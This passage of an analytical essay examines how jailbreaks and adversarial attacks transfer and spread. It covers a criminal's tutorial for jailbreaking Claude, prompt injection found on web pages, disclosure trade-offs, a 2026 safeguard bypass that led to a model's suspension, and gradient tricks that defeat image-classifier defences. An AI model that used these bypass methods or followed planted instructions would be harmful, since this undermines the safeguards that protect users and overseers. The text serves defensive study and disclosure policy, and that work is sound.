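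Some attacks don't transfer at all. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports experiments on eight language models in which the attack changed a model's internal vectors directly instead of its input text. The models in each group used vectors of the same length, so an attack made on one could be applied to another, but it did not work there. This is compatible with the results of Angell and colleagues. Two models may relate concepts to each other in similar ways but represent them with different vectors, in which case a text attack could work on both, while a change to the vectors would work only on the model it was made for.

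Even text jailbreaks transfer unevenly. Shen and colleagues tried their 55 prompts, which people had originally written for ChatGPT, on several other models.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
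| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

On Google's PaLM 2, the average prompt added less than three percentage points, while the best added 38. An attacker who copied one prompt at random would probably have gained little, but trying all 55 would have turned up one that worked. Dolly refused almost nothing even without the prompts, so we can learn little about transfer from its high figures.

### From tutorial to product

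By late 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, users of prompt-sharing websites had begun to bundle jailbreaks with models and offer them as a kind of service. These bundles help people who don't want to try 55 prompts themselves.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a free tutorial on a cybercrime forum with six named techniques for getting Claude Opus to write malicious software. Broadly, several of them disguise a malicious request as ordinary professional work or repeat a refused request in a milder form. Trim also listed other models to try if Claude refused, including one with its refusals removed that would run on a rented server for $3 an hour. The tutorial also said where to buy black-market access to Claude for $4. Another forum member replied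 in detail that the methods worked.

On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, an automated tool that looks for flaws in websites and was built almost entirely from other people's work. Penetration testing, or pentesting, normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Trim's tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the most serious flaws, another model, GLM-5, to write reports on how to exploit them, and fourteen conventional scanning tools for the remaining tasks. Trim said that Claude's instructions came from a leaked system prompt for Anthropic's Fable 5. A system prompt is the hidden text a developer uses to set up a model.

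Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells network security, and calls the case a blueprint that other criminals are starting to follow. There is less evidence for this than for the tool's existence. Trim claimed a 90% success rate for one of the techniques, but Maor reports no test of that claim and no count of victims or sales. In June, Trim was still giving free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to make money from the tool. It is also unclear how much the jailbroken model added to fourteen scanners that already worked without it.

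Maor also argues that a leaked system prompt greatly helps attackers because they can work around rules whose exact wording they know. That is plausible for rules that exist only in the prompt. A leak helps less against refusals that a developer has trained into the model or enforces with a separate classifier.

### Working backwards from the fix

A patch can also reveal an attack to people who didn't know about it. They can compare the program before and after the patch to see which lines changed, work out what the old lines did wrong, and write an input that exploits the mistake on unpatched machines. Rescorla knew of this only as a rumour in 2004, but by 2008 Brumley and colleagues had published *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible*.

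The best figures on what happens after disclosure come from *Before We Knew It* (2012). Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at Symantec, used data from 11 million computers running the company's antivirus software. They started with publicly known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched for those files in a record of programs the computers had downloaded since February 2008. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

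Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Attackers had used them secretly for 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws, the attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting a flaw rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that attackers merely repackaged the same files. They think it more likely that many people built the proven exploits into other malicious software.

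The size of the increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks differently before and after disclosure. Before disclosure, they counted downloads of known malicious files, and after it, they counted detections by antivirus software that had by then been updated to recognise the attacks. The earlier count would also have missed attacks whose files changed with every copy. A tenfold error could account for all of a twofold increase, though it would matter little to a 100,000-fold one.

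The figures also don't isolate the effect of patches. Attackers already had working exploits for all 18 flaws, and disclosure may have given them a reason to stop being discreet. In one 2011 attack, they sent an exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could. Separately, of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that malicious software began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days. This figure excludes flaws that nobody ever exploited, so it is not the share of all disclosed flaws that are attacked within a month.

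These attackers worked by hand or with simple tools. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that AI is changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. A model that reads code well is well suited to comparing two versions of a program.

A fix to a chatbot can show in its behaviour even when there is no patch to examine, as when GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 and 1. An attacker could have run the same test as Shen and colleagues and learned that a new wording might be enough to get around the fix.

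### Which techniques stay in papers

Few criminals seem to have used most of the research on adversarial examples. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also ran the study of a commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe, and they point out that the attackers' tricks are decades old.

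Papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a criminal also has to pay for people's time. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

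Working systems are also harder to query than the models in most papers. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, and the early ones block the mass querying that many black-box attacks need. The system also doesn't return its verdict immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

This evidence has a gap, though, because the phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. A well-computed adversarial example would have left the detector confident that the page was harmless, so it would never have entered the sample. Incident databases have a similar gap, since they contain only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their paper's title.

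Later papers differ on how much this matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade these systems, and argues that simple blind changes are the more practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could use much the same search strategy as Zou and colleagues but pick changes at random instead of computing gradients. This would be slower, but it might still work against a detector that is vulnerable to the gradient version. Testing with gradients can therefore help defenders even if attackers never use them.

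Language models also weaken the argument that attacks take too much computation, because one person can compute an adversarial suffix and thousands of others can paste it into their prompts. Yet the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected relied mainly on role-play, invented modes and similar stories. According to them, academic methods for generating jailbreaks often start from prompts like these, so researchers also reuse ideas from forums.

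Prompt injection is a good test of whether attackers reuse published research when copying is easy, since researchers have published prompts that make AI agents leak private data. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google looked for typical phrases, had a language model judge the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks and attempts to keep AI agents away or make assistants recommend a business. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google found no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

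Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no absolute numbers. Its search also left out most social media and could miss injections that didn't use the usual phrases. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint relied on similar phrases, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Searching for known phrases will find crude copies more easily than original attacks.

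*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these attacks actively weaponised, but its data are less dramatic. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for building and hiding injections, but 85.2% of the methods for getting round safeguards were social engineering, in which the text tries to persuade the model to obey. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 also found a page for a scam product with hidden instructions telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. This was the first such case it had seen, and it knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use.

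Attackers reuse techniques that arrive in a finished form, need no access to a model's internals and serve a purpose they already have. Role-play jailbreaks and software exploits meet all three conditions. Attackers rarely use gradient attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors because easier tricks still work. The published data-stealing prompts were finished and easy to copy, but Google attributes their absence from real attacks to AI systems often failing to carry out malicious instructions reliably, which left little to gain. It expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. If Google's explanation is right, a small Δ*U* has been the obstacle, and Δ*U* will rise every time someone gives an agent access to a mailbox or a bank account.

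## Should a newly found attack be published, withheld or reported privately?

Attackers copy finished techniques, so anyone who finds a new one has to decide who else should learn about it. The finder can publish it at once, tell nobody, or use coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the weakness privately to the system's maker and publishing only after the maker has had time to fix it.

### The case for each choice

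In the early 1990s, software makers often ignored private reports of flaws, so in 1993 frustrated users set up Bugtraq, a mailing list where people could publish them. Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a slow maker to fix it. It also warns users, who can then switch off a feature or stop giving an AI agent access to their mail, and it lets other researchers check the finding and look for defences. A jailbreak that works on one language model may also work on others, so publishing it can alert developers the finder never thought to warn.

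Withholding an attack makes most sense when it is easy to copy and nobody knows how to fix the weakness. If finding it took months of specialised work, the finder may be well ahead of everyone else, and even a private report increases the number of people who could leak it.

Coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it. Finders usually set a deadline, because without one the maker may never fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The drawback is that users remain exposed during the wait and don't know it.

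The best choice depends largely on whether the weakness can be repaired and how long that takes. Suppose an unrepaired weakness causes 100 units of harm a month once it is public. While it stays secret, there is a 50% chance that some attackers have found it independently, in which case they would cause 20 units a month, so the expected harm is 10 units a month. The system will stay in use for 24 months. The developer needs three months to repair the weakness after a private report, but only one under the pressure of publication.

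| Choice | The developer can repair it | Nobody can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 1 × 100 = 100 | 24 × 100 = 2,400 |
| Report privately, publish only after a repair | 3 × 10 = 30 | 24 × 10 = 240 |
| Report privately, publish after three months regardless | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × 10 + 21 × 100 = 2,130 |
| Tell nobody | 24 × 10 = 240 | 24 × 10 = 240 |

If a repair is possible, reporting the attack privately causes the least harm and withholding it causes the most. Publishing at once would be best if attackers were already using the weakness widely, because it would add little harm and still speed up the repair. If no repair is possible, a private report prevents no harm in this simple model, though a real developer could at least watch for the attack or restrict the product. Publishing after a fixed deadline, which works well for ordinary software, is then nearly as harmful as publishing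 at once.

### What changes when the weakness is in a model

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, they consider how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. They conclude that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work.

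They were considering AI research in general, including methods that could help people produce fake images and text. Jailbreaks and adversarial examples are closer to software flaws, since each is a weakness in an existing system that somebody maintains, but they still differ on several of these conditions.

Above all, a jailbreak may have no fix. A programmer can usually correct a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, without losing any useful function. A jailbreak exploits patterns spread through a whole network, so there are no faulty lines to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse the request or add a safety classifier, but reworded versions may still get through and honest users may have their requests blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

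Developers who run a model on their own servers can deliver a fix, if they have one, faster than software makers can. But attackers need less skill to paste a jailbreak than to turn a software flaw into an exploit, which is a reason not to tell anyone except the developer. Because attackers may well think of the same technique themselves, there is also reason to tell the developer quickly.

Finders can also publish only part of what they know. For example, they might describe a weakness and how often the attack succeeded but leave out the working prompt. This helps other developers check their own models, though a skilled attacker may be able to work out the rest. How much to leave out is harder to decide for an automated method, because the description of the method is the valuable part. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a fully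 automated method that develops universal jailbreaks using only information about whether the system blocks an input. The institute shared information about the method as part of what it called a responsible disclosure process, and thought it also mattered to people other than AI developers.

### Who receives the report, and what protects the sender

Coordinated disclosure works only if someone is ready to receive the report and the finder isn't afraid to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers are well behind software makers on both points. Software companies commonly publish an address for reports and rules about what outsiders may test, and they often offer a bug bounty. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may have none of these, and may end up posting the flaw on social media or telling only one of several affected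 developers.

Longpre and colleagues propose a standard flaw report, which would record details including the system and version, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and whom it could harm. A developer who receives hundreds of reports could then sort them quickly. They also want developers to accept reports about many kinds of flaws, not just conventional security bugs. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, for example, without having a security bug.

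Outside testers need legal protection because testing a safeguard usually means trying to break it, which a developer's terms of service may forbid. A tester could lose an account or face a lawsuit for work that helps the developer. Longpre and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules have to be fairly precise because a criminal could also claim to have been testing.

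Their last proposal is a shared body that passes reports on to everyone affected, because an attack on one company's model may also work on others. If a jailbreak works on models from five companies, a private report to one of them leaves the other four exposed, and an announcement by that company may alert attackers to the weakness in all five. Sharing reports also means that more people learn of the attack before a fix exists, so the body would have to decide who needs to know.

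A developer's safe harbour can't settle what a government will do with a report. That became important in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, went to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

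Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and says Anthropic did not pay her. She explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 would not review the code for security problems but would fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

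*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. But on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

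At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred foreign nationals from both models without government approval. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export, even inside the country, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

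The administration says Anthropic left it no choice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports Sacks's reply to the claim that the bypass was minor. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hardly minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

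Anthropic says it never had a fair chance to respond. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to the company who denies that Anthropic refused to fix anything. In a public statement, Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with such a weakness, no developer could release a new one.

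The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused, and nobody has published a record of the calls. Both say Anthropic described the bypass as minor. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon may have taken that description as a refusal, while Anthropic may have thought it was still discussing the evidence.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Amazon's report might have had much less effect on a company with better relations in Washington.

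### How dangerous was the bypass?

An attacker did not need Fable 5 to get these particular results. When Anthropic later ran the Amazon tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, though all three are less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic also tested eight models on the one exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

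The tests are less informative about what else the technique could have done. The Amazon researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and other models may find such flaws easily. On other code, the same request might have led Fable 5 to reveal a flaw that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in the report. A better test would have been to try the technique on code with flaws that were much harder to find and compare the results with those of Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

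Moussouris objects to calling the finding a bypass. Defenders need to ask a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why a fix matters and write tests that confirm it works, and she considers this help essential for defence to keep up with attack. Her description of what the researchers did is hard to reconcile with Fox Business's report that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Her argument also leaves a risk in place, because an attacker can learn from a patch where a previously unknown flaw is. A request to fix code looks the same whether the flaw is trivial or one that only Fable could have found.

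Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to the technique Amazon described, but after a fix, reworded jailbreaks often work better than the originals. Anthropic also says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one could affect many people. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the technique. A classifier that stops 99% of those and wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the rest will block 99 requests that use the technique and about 5,000 harmless ones. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that security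 professionals were complaining about blocked defensive work before the change.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which limits the disruption to honest users. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found all the flaws described in Amazon's report, so the new classifier prevents hardly any harm from those flaws. The classifier is useful only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws.

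On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had spent two weeks analysing and approving the model with Anthropic. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of ad hoc policymaking. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

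Amazon had reported its finding privately, as coordinated disclosure recommends, but the model was still shut down worldwide. Coordinated disclosure usually assumes that the recipient of a report will repair the weakness or ignore it, but a government can also withdraw the product. Withdrawal can be the right response to a serious weakness with no quick repair. Here it also took the model away from defenders, while attackers could still use alternatives. On 21 June, during the suspension, the criminal Trim launched an attack tool that ran on Opus 4.8. If developers come to expect withdrawals over minor findings, they may be less willing to give outsiders early access or share unfavourable results.

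### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. The industry had no agreed way to measure this, although software security has had a common severity score for years. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

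| Axis | What it measures | When the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and prompting skill a working attack takes | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
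| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level. They may then raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is.

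The separate rule for zero makes sense because the scores are added, while the total risk is roughly a product. A jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets, for ten times as many attackers, can do about a hundred times the harm. Adding scores has the same effect as multiplying risks if each point stands for a fixed multiple, but adding a zero doesn't bring the total to zero as multiplying by zero would. Without the rule, a famous and easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still score points on the other three axes.

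Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021 and affected a huge number of systems. In the draft's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model that month and it finds the flaw when no other tool can, so the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the score falls to CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

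Scores may fall quickly if downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI estimated. A jailbreak that scores highly today because it gives access to one model's unique abilities could lose most of its capability gain within a year. For weaknesses without a fix, waiting until other tools offer the same capability therefore seems more sensible than a fixed 90-day embargo. Before publication, someone would still have to check whether the technique works on newer and stronger models.

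The finder's decision also affects the score. A technique's discoverability rating rises from zero, when only a trusted reporter knows it, to full marks once it is on a public forum. Publication doesn't change the weakness in the model, but it lets more people exploit it.

For capability gain, the scale gives the most weight to jailbreaks that speed up experts. This suits a model that is especially dangerous because it finds flaws others can't, but it may understate the harm from novices. Trim's tutorial and tool offered people with little skill abilities that more experienced criminals already had. Ten thousand such users may be a serious risk even if one is not. The scale's measure of breadth doesn't capture this because it counts tasks rather than attackers.

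Judging capability gain also requires comparisons with other models, and the company best placed to make them is often the one whose product is being judged. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the flaws in Amazon's report would score at or near CJS-0 under the draft's zero-gain rule. Anthropic may well be right, but officials who distrusted the company in June would have had little reason to accept its score. An assessment by an outside body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would be more convincing. Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft, has asked for criticism and expects to revise it.

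Alongside the draft, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. These measures provide some of what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but for a narrower range of flaws. For example, the programme excludes techniques that only reveal the system prompt.

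### A jailbreak that its finder kept back

SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 soon after its release. Anthropic said on both 12 and 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count Pliny's as one. In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it.

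If the claim was true, there was a good case for not publishing. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given many people abilities close to those of Mythos, so it would have scored highly for capability gain and breadth. Publishing the prompt would also have raised its discoverability score to the maximum before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

But outsiders can't check a jailbreak they haven't seen. A finder can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code computed from its text, and reveal the prompt later to prove they had it at the time. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the prompt worked, but a private demonstration to the developer or a government testing institute would. Showing the developer would also give it something to train a classifier on. Keeping a jailbreak from the developer as well as the public makes sense only if the developer can do nothing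 useful with it or is likely to leak it, because otherwise the weakness stays open for the next person who finds it.

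## Why did most defences for image classifiers fall to new attacks?

Researchers have been trying to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples for more than a decade, but others have broken most of their defences soon after publication. Both sides usually published their methods, so we know in some detail what went wrong. Many of the defences made adversarial examples harder to find with the usual attack but did little to reduce their number.

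### How the attack follows the gradient

The evasion problem is usually written in terms of the classifier's loss *L*, which measures how far its output for a picture *x* is from the correct answer *y*. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network, and the attacker raises it by adjusting the picture:

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*.

Here *δ* is the change to the picture and *ε* is the most that any single colour value may change. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object. This research sets *ε* to about 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the change is hard to see.

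The usual way to solve this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. The attacker starts from a random point within *ε* of the original picture, computes the gradient and moves every colour value by a small step *α* in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value ends up more than *ε* from where it was in the original, the attacker moves it back to the limit, and this is the "projection". Then the whole procedure repeats:

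*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))],

where Π is the projection. With *ε* = 8 and *α* = 2, a value of 100 might rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection would bring it back to 108.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

PGD needs a good gradient to work. A defence can therefore defeat it by making the gradient zero, random or misleading, even if the network would still misclassify the altered pictures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how common such defences were and how to get round them.

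Take a picture with a single colour value, *x* = 100, which the attacker may change by up to 8. Suppose the wrong class leads the right one by

*f*(*u*) = 0.5*u* − 52,

where *u* is the value that reaches the classifier. At 100 the lead is −2, so the classifier is right. Its slope is 0.5, so PGD raises *x*, and at 106 the lead is +1 and the classifier is wrong.

A defence *g* could round the value *x* to the nearest ten before the classifier receives it. Changing *x* from 100 to 100.1 would then have no effect, because *g* returns 100 in both cases. By the chain rule, the gradient is 0.5 × *g*′(*x*), and *g*′(*x*) is zero everywhere except at the jumps. PGD therefore never changes *x*, and a researcher who tests the defence this way will think it works perfectly.

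The attacker can get round this because a network computes its answer in a forward pass, from input to output, and its gradient in a separate backward pass. The attacker keeps the real rounding in the forward pass but treats it in the backward pass as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. This is reasonable because a rounded value is close to the original, and it makes *g*′(*x*) equal to 1, so the gradient is 0.5 again. Steps of 2 take *x* to 102 and 104, which still round to 100, and then to 106, which rounds to 110. The wrong class now leads by 0.5 × 110 − 52 = +3, so the defended classifier is wrong by a larger margin than the undefended one was.

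Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If the identity is a poor substitute for some part of a defence, the attacker looks for another smooth function that resembles that part. The substitute makes the gradients slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well worked far worse or failed completely, presumably because the attacker was then attacking a different classifier.

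Random defences need a different remedy. Suppose a defence resizes each picture by a random amount before classifying it. For one colour value, five random sizes might give gradients of +4, −3, +2, −1 and +3. An attacker who looks at only one of them has a two in five chance of moving the value the wrong way. The average is +1, so on the whole raising the value helps. In general, if *r* stands for the defence's random choice, the attacker uses

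∇E[*L*ᵣ(*x*)] = E[∇*L*ᵣ(*x*)] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*ᵣᵢ(*x*),

the average gradient over *n* random draws. The attacker needs to know what kind of random choices the defence makes, but can't know and doesn't need to know the next one.

Defenders can check for hidden gradients. An attack with many steps should beat a single-step attack, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box one. An attacker with no limit on *ε* should always succeed, since they could turn every picture the same shade of grey. If a classifier still looks accurate against such an attacker, the attack is failing for a reason other than robustness.

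### The defences of 2016 to 2020

Defensive distillation was an early example. It uses a number called the temperature, *T*, which divides the network's raw scores *z* before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities, and then runs the second at *T* = 1. Training at *T* = 100 makes the raw scores about 100 times larger. In an ordinary network, the right class might lead the next one by 5 points, which gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. With a lead of 500 points, the runner-up's probability is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the gradient also comes out as zero.

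On handwritten digits, defensive distillation cut the success rate of the attack then in use to about 0.45%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which is roughly PGD with a single step. That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the scores by *T* again before computing the gradient, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. With this and two other small changes, the original attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. Its success rate against an ordinary network was 86%, so distillation had given no protection.

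*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced an attack that uses the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. To make the network choose a target class *t*, the attack lowers the highest other score relative to the score for *t*, while keeping the change to the picture small. It succeeded every time against distilled networks. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%, but it had no measurable effect on how much the new attack had to change the picture.

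Adversarial examples were hard to classify correctly, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded them all. Five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about the detector, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

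One of these methods gave the network an extra class for adversarial examples and trained it to recognise them. It caught 98.5% of adversarial digits that attackers had made for an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then ran their 2016 attack on the defended network, extra class included, and it succeeded every time with only 10% more change to the picture. For a detector that was separate from the classifier, they wrote a function that combined the two into one larger classifier, then used the same attack. The detectors had learned to recognise the output of a particular attack, and an attacker who knew this could make adversarial examples that looked different to them.

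By 2018 the standard test for a defence was an attack with many gradient steps. This may have favoured the wrong defences, because one that breaks the gradient passes easily. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye's team broke six of these completely and one partly, using existing gradient methods with the backward-pass trick and averaging, which Athalye and other co-workers had introduced a year earlier. The researchers who proposed one random defence had dismissed an attack over many more of its random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

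Researchers then took adaptive attacks more seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them with existing tools. The defenders had often copied an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence, or had stopped it too early.

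The table gives some results from Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020). The figures are accuracy under attack, and they aren't comparable between rows because the images and the size of the permitted change differ.

| Defence | Year of attack | Claimed | After the attack | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones) | 2018 | 50% | 0% | Used a smooth substitute in the backward pass |
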